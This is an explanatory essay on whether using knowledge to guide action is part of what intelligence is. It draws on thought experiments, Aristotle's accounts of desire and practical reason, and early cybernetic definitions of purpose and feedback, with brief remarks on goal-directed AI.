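# Is acting on knowledge part of what intelligence is, and what would that mean for goal-directed AI?

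## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Some philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers hold that a system is intelligent only if what it knows guides what it does. Others hold that understanding doesn't require action, so a mind could know a great deal and pursue nothing. The disagreement is much older than computers. Aristotle asked why thought alone moves nothing, and in the 1940s the founders of cybernetics tried to explain purpose in animals and machines by feedback. The disagreement has since become practical, because AI developers can choose, up to a point, whether a system with a lot of knowledge should also act on it.

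### Three machines and a railway station

Imagine three machines in a large city, and a station that somebody might want to reach.

The Atlas holds a perfect map of the city. It uses the map to compute the quickest route between any two doors and to forecast tomorrow's traffic. But it never moves or answers a question, and if an engineer added wheels or a screen, nothing inside it would use them.

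The Moth always rolls toward the brightest light in view. It has no map, but the brightest light in the city hangs over the station, so the Moth gets there.

The Courier has a map with some mistakes. It picks a route to the station and sets off. When it finds a bridge closed, it looks for another way round.

It is hard to deny that the Courier has some intelligence about the city. The Moth seems to have none, since it would end up at the football ground if someone hung a brighter lamp there. The Atlas knows more than the Courier does (if "knows" is the right word for a map that nothing outside it ever consults), and it reasons about what it knows, but people disagree about whether that is enough for intelligence.

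The *constitutive claim* is that using knowledge to guide action is part of what intelligence is, and not merely a common effect or sign of it. If this is true, the Atlas is not intelligent, however good its map. The opposing *separability view* is that a system could be highly intelligent without acting on what it knows, or having any disposition to. On that view, the Atlas may well be the most intelligent of the three. Both sides can agree that the Moth is not intelligent, because it gets to the right place without knowing anything about it. Success is therefore not enough for intelligence under the constitutive claim, since knowledge must produce the success.

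The Atlas and the Moth both have counterparts in the history of science. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats in a maze form a kind of map of it. His critic Edwin Guthrie complained that a theory of this sort leaves the rat "buried in thought", because it credits the animal with knowing where the food is but never explains why it walks there. In *Images and Plans*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram accept Tolman's maps but agree with Guthrie that the theory doesn't explain how knowledge leads to action. They were asking what a theory of behaviour must contain, though, so this gap in the explanation doesn't by itself establish what intelligence is.

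Rodney Brooks's robots resemble the Moth, though real machines seldom lack internal representations as completely as it does. One of them, Allen, had separate control layers for avoiding obstacles, wandering and exploring, and its seemingly purposeful behaviour came from the competition between them. According to Brooks, it could get down a hallway without a model of one. *Embodied Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, records a doubt about this, since the layers send one another signals that look much like "go ahead" and "stop". Whether such signals amount to representing the world depends on one's theory of representation.

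*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives a more everyday version of the case. Two people predict rain equally well, but only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence were just accurate prediction, the two would be equally intelligent, and a weather-forecasting system would be intelligent too. Chen finds both results unacceptable. The forecasting system is the better example, because the person without the umbrella may not mind getting wet and, if so, is still acting on what they know, toward a different end.

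### Working definitions

*Knowledge* here means information a system holds about how things are or would be, in a form that some process in the system can use. An *action* is something a system does that affects its surroundings. Answering a question counts as an action, so the Atlas has to be silent as well as still.

Many philosophers use a stricter sense of action. In the tradition of Donald Davidson, an agent acts for reasons, and its beliefs and desires explain what it does. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out that AI systems are not known to have such mental states, so the stricter sense puts their agency in doubt from the start. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) illustrates a looser tradition with a robot that crosses a room and carries out complex activities there without humanlike beliefs about the room. The looser sense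 is more useful for comparing people, animals and machines because it leaves open whether AI systems are agents.

Behaviour is *goal-directed* when something selects or corrects it to bring about a particular outcome. An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. A *world model* is an internal representation that a system can use to predict what will happen, including what its own actions would cause. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Of these last two, the Moth has only a policy, the Atlas has only a world model, and the Courier has both and uses its model to choose actions. A system's knowledge and action are *integrated* when its knowledge regularly shapes what it does in this way, in the service of some end.

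Integration comes in degrees. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, set three conditions for what they call functional agency. A system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and change its behaviour when that relation changes. A thermostat meets only the first. The relation between heating and temperature is in its design and the physics of the room, and if somebody wired the heater backwards, the thermostat would go on switching it as before. A self-driving car does better because it models how steering and braking will affect its position and speed. People can also imagine what would have happened had they acted differently, and can abandon a whole way of thinking when it fails.

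*Reinforcement learning* is a machine learning method in which a system tries actions and the training process adjusts it toward those that earn more reward. A *language model* is an AI system trained first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and complete tasks.

### Part, cause or sign

The most important term in the claim is "constitutive", and two weaker relations are easy to mistake for it. *4E Cognition* (Newen and Gallagher, 2026), an encyclopedia article on theories that tie the mind to the body and its surroundings, explains the word using a car. Having a motor is constitutive of being an automobile. Fuel is only causally relevant, because a car with an empty tank will not run but is still a car.

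Hardly anyone denies that action at least helps intelligence develop. People learn by acting, and sometimes they seem unable to learn otherwise. Newen and Gallagher describe a device that turned images from a head-mounted camera into touch on the skin or tongue of a person who had lost their sight. After only hours of practice, the person could recognise the shape of a table and the chairs around it, but only if they controlled the camera's movements themselves. This is striking evidence that movement matters to perception, but movement could still be a cause of the skill rather than part of it.

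The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the inference that something is part of a process because it is causally connected to it. Their example, which *Embodied Cognition* reports, is a bowling ball whose spin interacts with the surface of the lane; nobody concludes that the spinning extends into the lane. Their opponents answer that they have only ever relied on things that belong to a continuing loop, as when someone works out a thought by writing on paper and rereading it. This answer has some force, but it means that establishing the constitutive claim takes more than collecting cases in which acting helped.

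Suppose the Courier learned its map by driving around, and then its owner chains it to a wall. If it is still as intelligent as before, the driving helped produce its intelligence but was not part of it. The constitutive claim, at least in its more modest versions, can accept this result because the chained Courier still has a disposition that the Atlas lacks. It would use its map as soon as someone removed the chain. The same reasoning answers the objection that the claim would make paralysed people stupid.

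Action can also be a *sign* of intelligence. We mostly find out how intelligent something is by watching what it does, but that doesn't mean intelligence consists in doing it. Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, treats performance as evidence for competence and holds that a thing can be intelligent without ever having had the chance to show it. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation, can likewise be mistaken for a definition of intelligence. According to Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, Turing took success to be sufficient but not necessary for thinking, and he said outright that he did not want to give a definition.

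Block argues that passing the Turing test is not even sufficient for intelligence. He imagines a machine whose programmers have stored a sensible reply for every possible turn in every possible hour-long conversation. The machine would be too big to exist, but the idea contains no contradiction, and the machine would pass the test with what Block calls the intelligence of a jukebox. A defender of the constitutive claim can agree with him, because the claim requires more than the right outward behaviour: the machine's own knowledge must guide its replies, and this machine has no such knowledge.

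The evidential and constitutive readings can be close. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter observe that without an objective, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences. This is nearly right as a point about evidence, though an engineer could still open the Atlas and read its map. To show that the Atlas has no intelligence, we would also have to assume that a difference that never shows in behaviour is no difference, which is the behaviourism Block was attacking. Legg and Hutter do define intelligence by the ability to achieve goals, but as a reasonable choice of what is worth measuring in machines.

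The philosopher Alva Noë's account of perception is a fully constitutive claim. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in perception*, holds that perception, action and thought cannot be separated, and doubts that their separation is even conceivable. He rejects the picture on which perception is input from world to mind, action is output from mind to world, and thought goes on in between, so that one could in principle have any of them without the rest. Evidence that moving helps us see would not be enough to establish his claim. The constitutive claim about intelligence likewise needs more than evidence that acting helps, although it need not go as far as Noë's.

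### How much the claim asks for

The claim that intelligence involves acting on knowledge comes in at least three strengths.

The *weak form* requires only a disposition to use knowledge when an end is given. A Courier that sits in its garage until a customer names an address satisfies it, but the Atlas does not. A system that only answers questions also appears to satisfy it, provided its knowledge shapes the answers.

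The *middle form* requires the system itself to have goals. The usual example is a chess program, which Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. The preference can come from a programmer, as long as the system, while it runs, steers toward an outcome without waiting for a user to supply the goal each time.

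Under the *strong form*, an intelligent system must have ends of its own, as living things do. A bacterium that fails to find food dies, and nobody has to assign it the task of eating. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, which is all that their functional agency requires, from autonomy in ends, which is generating one's own goals. The Courier has autonomy only in means, so by the strong form it is not intelligent, and probably no existing machine is.

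Many disputes in this area arise because writers, even careful ones, switch between the three forms of the claim. A 2009 proposal by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues lists "normativity" among the conditions of minimal agency. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) explains normativity as behaviour guided by specific goals, while Miehling and colleagues, citing the same proposal, explain it as generating one's own goals. A chess program meets the first description but not the second. Chen's definition shifts in a similar way. Chen first defines intelligence as an *ability* to predict accurately and to benefit from the prediction, which sounds like the weak form, but then adds that the intelligent subject must be motivated to gain the benefit, which is at least the middle form. One of Chen's reasons for including benefit is that a creature has no survival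 advantage without it, which applies to organisms and not obviously to anything else.

The slide between forms of the claim matters because an argument about one form does not carry over to the others. If knowledge is useless to a system that cannot apply it, that supports the weak form but has no bearing on whether the system must want anything. The fact that a machine's goals all come from its makers, if shown, would count against its having ends of its own, but would not affect the weak and middle forms.

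Whether acting on knowledge is part of intelligence may be more than a question of how to define a word. Chen, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, grants that a definition of this kind cannot be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for science. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines intelligence as predicting the world and steering it toward outcomes, and accepts that others may prefer another definition. But Block points out that we can define water either by what the word means, the clear liquid in lakes and oceans, or by what the stuff turns out to be, H₂O. If intelligence is at all like water in this respect, we have to discover whether the processes that make a system good at knowing things already involve using knowledge to steer, because choosing a definition won't settle it.

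### Why it matters for AI

Bengio and colleagues treat intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act as three separate properties, and argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the catastrophic dangers they worry about. On their account, a language model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, but further training typically makes it so. If the properties can be separated, developers could try to build a system that knows a great deal but has no goals. Several proposals for AI without goals start from the hope that this is possible.

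Under the middle form of the constitutive claim, such a system could not count as intelligent. The weak form would allow it to, as long as it used its knowledge when asked. Whether a system must have goals to be intelligent is a separate question from whether its intelligence limits what those goals could be.

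## Aristotle on why thought alone moves nothing

Aristotle reports in *De Anima* (*On the Soul*, fourth century BC) that nearly all earlier Greek thinkers defined the soul, meaning whatever makes a living thing alive, by two features. It starts movement, and it perceives or knows. Thales said that a magnet has a soul because it moves iron. Empedocles explained knowledge by saying that like knows like, so he held that the soul is made of all the elements and that we see earth with earth and fire with fire.

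A few tried to account for both marks at once. Democritus held that soul and mind are one thing, made of round atoms, which move most easily and so set the body moving. Anaxagoras made mind the cause that set the whole universe in motion. Others called the soul a self-moving number. None of these accounts connects what a creature knows with where it goes. Democritus's atoms, for example, might keep a hare moving, but they wouldn't explain why it runs away from a fox.

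In Book III of *De Anima*, Aristotle attributes two powers to the animal soul. One is the power to discriminate, which covers both perceiving and thinking, and the other is the power to start movement from place to place. Having already discussed perception and thought at length, he asks what in the soul makes an animal move.

### Ruling out the candidates

Aristotle applies roughly the same test to each power of the soul. If a power could produce movement by itself, whatever has it should move.

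Aristotle rules out nutrition as the cause of animal movement because plants feed and grow but don't move from place to place. Also, an animal always moves toward or away from something it wants or imagines, and nutrition has no such object.

Perception alone does not explain movement either, because some animals perceive but stay fixed in one place all their lives. Aristotle probably had sponges and oysters in mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* (2000). He argues that these animals lack the power to travel, and not just the organs for it, on the principle that nature does nothing without a purpose and leaves out nothing necessary. They mature and reproduce, so they are not defective, and if they had the power to travel they would also have the organs. Few biologists would now accept that principle, but the argument hardly needs it, since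 an oyster can still perceive without going anywhere.

Aristotle gives a different reason why theoretical intellect, which thinks about how things are, does not produce movement. It never thinks about what to do, so it never concludes that anything should be pursued or avoided. People can think of something terrifying without concluding that they should be afraid, though their hearts may jump. And even when they do conclude that they should avoid something, they sometimes follow their desires instead.

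Aristotle's last example against intellect as the source of movement is a doctor. Someone can know medicine without healing anybody, so he concludes that acting on knowledge must require something besides the knowledge. The example is a good one because a doctor knows as much medicine at dinner as at the bedside. But it shows only that knowledge is not enough for action. It doesn't show that a mind could have knowledge with no disposition to use it, because the doctor at dinner would presumably get up if another guest began to choke. The argument therefore doesn't refute the weak form of the constitutive claim, which requires only such a disposition.

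After ruling out intellect, Aristotle applies the same test to desire. Desire also fails, because people who resist temptation have the desire but don't act on it. Every candidate has now failed, which suggests that the test is wrong to require each power to move the animal alone.

### Desire and its object

In the next chapter Aristotle starts again with two sources of movement, desire and thought, and here he counts imagination as a kind of thought. In his view, other animals can imagine things but cannot calculate, and people often follow what they imagine even when it conflicts with what they know. The thought he has in mind is practical, the kind that works out how to achieve an end. A person starts from something they want and reasons back to something they can do, which becomes the first step of the action.

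Aristotle then reduces the two sources of movement, thought and desire, to one. Thought never produces movement without desire, but desire can produce movement contrary to thought. So desire moves the animal, or rather the object of desire does, since it arouses the desire.

"Desire" here is a broad term that covers appetite for pleasure, a spirited desire for honour, and wish, which is a rational kind of desire. People who resist temptation can therefore still be acting on desire. Someone who turns down a second cake because she wants to stay healthy defeats an appetite by acting on a wish. *Aristotle's Psychology* similarly suggests that the earlier objection about people who resist temptation perhaps applied to only one kind of desire.

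Desire alone can't move an animal either. Aristotle holds that no animal can desire anything without imagination, and that the object of desire moves an animal only when the animal apprehends it in thought or imagination. The object must also be, or at least seem to be, a good that action could bring about.

Aristotle goes further when he discusses perception. He says that perceiving something is like merely stating it, but when the thing is pleasant or painful, the soul in a way affirms or denies it, and pursues or avoids it. The powers to desire and to perceive are not different from each other, although "their being is different". Bermúdez, in *Can reason establish the goals of action?*, takes this to mean that perception, desire and movement form one functional unit, whose aspects have different definitions but always become active together. He cites Aristotle's remark that the smell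 of food is pleasant to the hungry and not to those who have eaten enough. On this view, a hungry dog that smells meat as pleasant is already drawn to it, without a separate step of checking whether it wants any.

This passage comes closer than any other in *De Anima* to making pursuit part of knowing, but it applies only to things that are pleasant or painful to the creature perceiving them. Aristotle compares perceiving to plain statement, which leaves room for perceiving other things without wanting anything.

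### Unmoved mover, moved mover, moved thing

Earlier thinkers could explain how the soul moves the body by saying that the soul is in motion and passes its motion on. Aristotle makes the problem harder for himself by denying that the soul can be in motion, because it is not an extended thing. He also denies that anything can strictly move itself, so whenever something moves, one thing must move another. His solution in *De Anima* has three parts. A good that the animal could attain causes motion without itself moving. The good sets desire in motion, and desire then moves the body, so that the animal is the thing moved.

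Klaus Corcilius, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), interprets the first mover as, strictly speaking, the animal's awareness of an object rather than the object itself. Figs in a closed jar don't attract someone who doesn't know they are there. Awareness can be an unmoved mover because perceiving is an activity of the soul that doesn't change the soul.

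The second part is the body's reaction. According to Corcilius, an animal feels pleasure when it perceives something good for its survival, and its body grows warmer. Something harmful causes pain and a chill. Desire consists of this heating or cooling together with the perception that causes it. The temperature change makes a gas near the heart, the "connate pneuma", expand or contract. This pushes and pulls on the tendons and joints, and the animal walks.

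Aristotle's physiology is wrong, but the structure of his explanation doesn't depend on it. *On the Motion of Animals* (*De Motu Animalium*), the short treatise Corcilius is interpreting, compares an animal to an automatic puppet, in which one tiny movement releases the levers and sets the whole figure going. It also compares the heart to a rudder, which swings the prow a long way when a sailor shifts it slightly. A small change at the centre can have large effects because of the way the rest is built. In the same way, Corcilius argues, awareness of food can move a body because the body is naturally built to react to such awareness in ways that preserve itself.

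The theory applies to every animal that moves itself, from humans down to insects. It describes how knowledge and action are integrated without anyone having to supply the goal. Aristotle's animals pursue what is good for them because of what they are, whereas the Courier needed a customer to name an address.

### A syllogism that ends in an action

*On the Motion of Animals* also discusses why thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes doesn't. Aristotle compares action with proof. In a science, someone who puts two premises together sees the conclusion at once. In practical reasoning, the immediate result of combining two premises is an action. Later philosophers called this kind of reasoning the practical syllogism.

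In one of Aristotle's examples, a man needs something to cover himself. A coat would cover him, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he makes one. If a coat requires cloth, and cloth requires wool, he begins by getting wool. Aristotle says that the premises of action are of two kinds, "of the good and of the possible". The man's need for a covering is a premise of the good, and the fact that a coat would cover him is a premise of the possible.

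Aristotle says explicitly that the conclusion is an action. If we take him at his word, the man draws the conclusion by starting on the coat. He does not first judge that he should make one and then wait for something else to prompt him to act. If he held both premises and stayed in his chair, though nothing prevented him from acting, he would not have finished reasoning.

Parts of the passage don't fit this reading well. The man's first conclusion, that he needs a coat, is plainly a thought. Aristotle says the final conclusion is an action, but he states it in words, as "I must make a coat". On this reading, it is also hard to say what the man has concluded if something prevents him from starting.

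Corcilius avoids these difficulties by treating the whole comparison as an analogy. Movement follows when a desire and the recognition of a desired object are both present, just as a conclusion follows from two premises. A thirsty animal wants to drink, sees water and drinks, without deliberating. On this reading Aristotle is stating the conditions that trigger movement in any animal, not describing how people deliberate or what reasons they would give. Deliberation is then a more demanding way for humans to recognise what would satisfy a desire.

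Scholars disagree about the practical syllogism. The traditional view is that it illustrates human deliberation, and Corcilius refers readers to Martha Nussbaum and John Cooper for interpretations that differ from his. His reading fits the treatise well, because the theory there has to cover insects. It fits the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle's main work on how to live, less well. There Aristotle writes of syllogisms about things to be done that start from a view of what is best, and insects have no such view. He may have used the same pattern for two purposes.

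How much Aristotle supports the constitutive claim depends on this dispute. If an action can literally be the conclusion of reasoning, then acting is part of at least one kind of thinking. If the syllogism instead describes what triggers an action, Aristotle has shown only that cognition and desire jointly cause movement, which someone who holds the separability view can accept.

### The drunk who recites Empedocles

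On either reading, the right premises should lead straight to action unless something interferes. Yet people often seem to know what they should do and then do something else. Socrates had argued that knowledge is never overpowered in this way. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle tries to explain these cases by distinguishing different ways of knowing something.

People can have knowledge without using it. It would be strange for people to act against knowledge they were using at that moment, but much less strange if they were not using it. They can also use one premise and not the other. A man may know that dry food is good for human beings and that he is one, yet fail to notice or bear in mind that the food in front of him is dry.

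Aristotle argues that people who are asleep, mad or drunk have their knowledge in one sense but not in another, and that anger and sexual desire put people in a similar state because these passions visibly alter the body. Such people can still say the right words, but that doesn't prove they know in the full sense. A drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles, and a beginner can string together the phrases of a subject without yet knowing it. To know something properly, we have to make it part of ourselves, which takes time. People who lack self-control talk about what they ought to do the way actors speak their lines.

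Aristotle applies this to a person faced with something sweet. The person holds a general belief that forbids tasting it, but also believes that sweet things are pleasant and that this thing is sweet, and has an appetite for sweet things. The belief that this thing is sweet is the active one, and the appetite moves the body toward the sweet thing. Under the appetite's influence, the person either lacks the particular premise that the prohibition needs or can only say it without understanding, as a drunk recites Empedocles. Other animals never lack self-control in this sense, because they have no general beliefs to act against.

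So Aristotle ends up surprisingly close to Socrates. He thinks passion overcomes only perceptual knowledge, which is about the particular case, and not knowledge in the full sense.

This helps a defender of the constitutive claim, since it means that someone can state a truth without fully knowing it. But if we can say that anyone who fails to act didn't really know, then no failure to act could count against the claim. Aristotle partly avoids this problem because he says what has gone wrong in the body, and somebody could check that without first looking at whether the person acted. He even leaves it to students of nature to explain how the person recovers, as they would explain how a drunk sobers up.

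But the account also supplies evidence for the other side. The person holds the general belief that forbids the sweet thing throughout, but for the moment it doesn't guide what they do. *De Anima* had used the same weakness to show that thought can give an order without the body moving. The two discussions are consistent if the order comes from knowledge the person has but isn't fully using. In that case, knowledge and its use are distinct, even in practical matters.

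### Cleverness and practical wisdom

So far "desire" has meant desire for anything that seems good. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what it takes to pursue ends well, and distinguishes two abilities, either of which we might call practical intelligence.

Aristotle defines cleverness (*deinotes*) as the ability to do whatever leads to a goal we have set ourselves, and to reach it. We praise cleverness when the goal is noble and call it mere smartness when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) requires both cleverness and a good goal. A clever bad man may calculate correctly and get exactly what he set out to get, but what he gets will be a great evil, and Aristotle won't call that deliberating well. Practical reasoning has to start from some view of what is best, and wickedness distorts that view, so he concludes that nobody can be practically wise without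 being good.

Aristotle makes the same point by contrasting practical wisdom with craft. We think better of a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose than of one who makes it by accident, because the first has the skill and chose not to use it. In matters of practical wisdom, the deliberate mistake is worse, because a person who sees the right thing to do and chooses to do something else shows a lack of practical wisdom. A doctor keeps all her medical skill while she is at dinner, but a person who never acted wisely could not be practically wise.

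Aristotle also describes a third ability, understanding, which deals with the same matters as practical wisdom but only judges, whereas practical wisdom gives commands. A person of good understanding can tell whether somebody else's advice about how to live is sound. Understanding is an intellectual ability that concerns action but doesn't consist in acting.

Cleverness can't supply good ends. Aristotle says that virtue gives us the right target and practical wisdom finds the right way to reach it, which suggests that reason has no part in choosing the target. According to Bermúdez, most scholars have resisted this conclusion. Some think character gives us only vague goals, such as living well, and reason has to decide what they amount to. Others think wish is a desire that belongs to reason from the start.

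Bermúdez finds both proposals hard to reconcile with the texts. Aristotle says repeatedly that we deliberate about what leads to our goals, not about the goals themselves. His example is a doctor, who does not deliberate about whether to heal, and healing is not a vague goal. He also never describes argument alone converting a vicious person to better ends. But Bermúdez thinks the opposing scholars, who leave goals entirely to character, can't explain how the rational part of the soul is supposed to rule the rest, so he proposes a middle position. On all of these views a clever person can reason well toward a bad end, but the scholars disagree about whether reason can correct that end.

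### Thinking with nothing to do

Aristotle's views on theoretical intellect are a serious obstacle to citing him in support of the constitutive claim. Some of his other views seem to support it. He ties perception to pursuit and practical wisdom to action, and he doubts that a person who merely recites the right words fully knows them.

Aristotle says in Book VI that intellect by itself moves nothing, and that only practical intellect, which aims at an end, moves anything. He isn't criticizing theoretical intellect, which needs only truth to be in a good state. Practical intellect also needs its truth to agree with right desire. He mentions that people called Thales and Anaxagoras wise but not practically wise, because they knew things that were remarkable, difficult, divine and useless but didn't know what was to their own advantage.

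He also ranks their kind of wisdom higher. Practical wisdom serves it as medicine serves health, by giving orders for its sake and not to it. Theoretical wisdom would be worth choosing even if it produced nothing. (He adds that it does produce happiness, but in the way that health makes people healthy, and not as a doctor does.)

In Book 10 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle concludes that the happiest life is the life of understanding, because understanding is what each person most truly is. He calls the life of justice, courage and the other moral virtues happy only in a secondary sense. Noble actions, he says, require many external things, while contemplation requires none of them and may even be hindered by them.

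Aristotle's extreme case is the gods. He considers them the happiest of all beings, but thinks it would be absurd to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits. *What Role Do Religious Institutions Play in Aristotle's Ideal Polis?*, an Oxford thesis, describes the common interpretation that his gods take no interest in human affairs and that prayer to them is futile. In the *Metaphysics*, the highest god's activity is thinking about thinking. This god causes movement without moving itself, much as a desired object moves an animal, and its knowledge doesn't guide anything. If intelligence required using knowledge to guide action, this god would not be intelligent, even though it is the best thinker in Aristotle's universe.

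How much this counts against the claim depends partly on whether human thought resembles the god's. *Aristotle on Divine and Human Contemplation* starts from the related puzzle that Aristotle looks for human happiness in an activity proper to human beings, but picks contemplation, which gods engage in too. One possible reply is that human contemplation differs from the gods'. Aristotle gives this some support in *De Anima*, where he says that nobody can learn or understand anything without the senses, and that the soul never thinks without an image. Whatever has senses also feels pleasure and pain, and so has desires. Any mortal creature with an intellect therefore has desires too.

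Human intellect comes with desire because it belongs to an animal. That connection doesn't support the claim that acting on knowledge is part of what intelligence is. Aristotle doesn't say that desiring is part of what theoretical thinking is, and his god, who thinks and needs nothing, suggests that it isn't.

Another reply appeals to the contemplative person's whole life. Jirsa (2017), in *Divine Activity and Human Life*, distinguishes happiness itself, which is contemplation, from the happy life, which also includes exercising the moral virtues. A philosopher has to eat and lives among other people. Someone who arranges a life around contemplation is also pursuing an end, and in the *Politics* Aristotle calls contemplation a kind of action. These points show that a human contemplator is an agent, but not that contemplating is a way of using knowledge to get something done.

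### Animals, practical reason and intellect

English speakers use "intelligence" for several things that Aristotle keeps apart, and he gives a different answer for each of them.

Aristotle comes close to the strong form of the claim, which requires a creature to have ends of its own, when he discusses animals. He holds that for an animal, perceiving something as good or bad for itself is the same as pursuing or avoiding it. He also reports that people credit some animals with practical wisdom because those animals show foresight about their own lives. Intelligence of this kind consists in using what the animal perceives for its own good. But Aristotle is talking about living bodies, which have a good of their own by nature, so his argument doesn't automatically apply to other things that have information and move.

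Practical reason fits the middle form, which requires a system to have goals, because it starts from something a person wants and would have no aim without it. Practical wisdom also requires good ends, which the constitutive claim does not. Cleverness is therefore the closer match, since it uses knowledge to reach an end, good or bad.

Aristotle's texts support the separability view for theoretical intellect, because he judges that intellect only by whether it has the truth. A defender of the weak form could reply that a sailor can steer by what an astronomer knows, so even knowledge of unchanging things is available for use. Aristotle could accept this, but by his standard the astronomer's intellect would be no better for it.

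## The cybernetic account of purpose and its critics

Aristotle explained an animal's movement by what it perceives, what it desires and what is good for it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow tried to define purpose without mentioning desire or the good, so that the definition would fit a torpedo as well as a cat. Their paper became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

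According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the gap between the current state and an intended one. Engineers had long used this kind of control in steam-engine governors and household thermostats, but describing animals and people in the same way was new.

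### Behaviour seen from outside

The paper begins with the behaviourist method of studying an object, which considers only the object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and how that output relates to its input (any outside event that changes the object). The method leaves out how the object works inside. Behaviour is then any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. By this standard, the Atlas does almost nothing however much it computes, though it may warm the room slightly.

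Rosenblueth and colleagues divide behaviour into classes, then divide the more interesting class again at each stage. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird, because the air supplies the energy that carries it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. Not every machine behaves purposefully. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves a purpose, but it isn't moving toward any final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose but can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun works. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, is an example of a machine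 the paper calls "intrinsically purposeful".

Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if feedback controls it. Here feedback means negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal determines what the object does next. (Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the input and corrects nothing.)

Finally, teleological behaviour can be *predictive* or non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to and shows no sign of predicting where that source will move. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower also has to foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. Prediction also depends on the senses. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict,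 because it can judge distance from a scent but not time.

The Moth fits this scheme because a machine that chases a light is one of the paper's examples. It belongs with the amoeba, among things that follow without predicting. It therefore has a purpose in the cybernetic sense, even though it knows nothing about the station. The Courier's map doesn't appear in the scheme because it is internal structure, which the method leaves out.

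"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not keep strictly to its method of comparing inputs with outputs. It admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, and to show that purpose is nonetheless real it turns to our awareness of our own voluntary actions. When we decide to drink from a glass, we choose the purpose and not the muscle contractions, which follow automatically. The paper suggests that physiologists had learned so little about voluntary action by stimulating the motor areas of the brain because the electrode sets off a movement without setting off a purpose. This is plausible, but it is about what happens inside a person, and nobody could reach it by comparing inputs with outputs.

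### The snake's strike

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", since an object needs some signal from the goal at some time to direct its behaviour. But a few lines later they describe a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. For example, a snake strikes at a frog so fast that visual signals received after the strike begins could not reach its muscles in time to change the movement.

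Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on teleology, attributes the contradiction to two senses of the word "feedback". The broad sense requires only that a signal from the goal start the behaviour, while the narrow sense requires signals to keep correcting the behaviour as it happens. The snake has feedback only in the broad sense.

This works for the snake, but the paper gives another example of purposeful behaviour without feedback, a machine set to hit a luminous object although it can't detect light. No signal from the goal ever reaches the machine. A person saw the light and aimed the machine at it. The machine seems no different from the gun, whose goal belongs to the person firing it.

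### Correcting too much

Feedback doesn't guarantee success, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a machine is 8 metres to the left of its target line. At each step it measures the error and moves back by a fraction *k* of it. An error *e* becomes *e* − *ke*, or (1 − *k*)*e*, so after *n* steps the error is (1 − *k*)ⁿ times its starting value.

| *k* | Each step multiplies the error by | Error in metres, from the start to step 4 |
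|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 8, −8, 8, −8, 8 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27, 40.5 |

A minus sign means that the machine has crossed to the other side of the line. With *k* at 1.5 it overshoots every time but still settles down. With *k* at 2.5 each correction carries it further from the line than it was before. The error shrinks only if *k* is between 0 and 2. (The snake gets a single step, so it needs a *k* very close to 1.)

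Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure in a machine that chases a moving light. It overshoots, gets a stronger signal from the other side, turns back too hard, and swings more and more widely until it misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The patient seems to have no trouble with movement at rest, but when asked to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, moves it in swings that grow as it gets closer, and the water spills. According to Wiener, whom Nahas quotes, the comparison came about when he asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot a pencil they are trying to pick up and then oscillate uncontrollably. Rosenblueth immediately named the condition, purpose tremor. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, which physiologists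 could then investigate.

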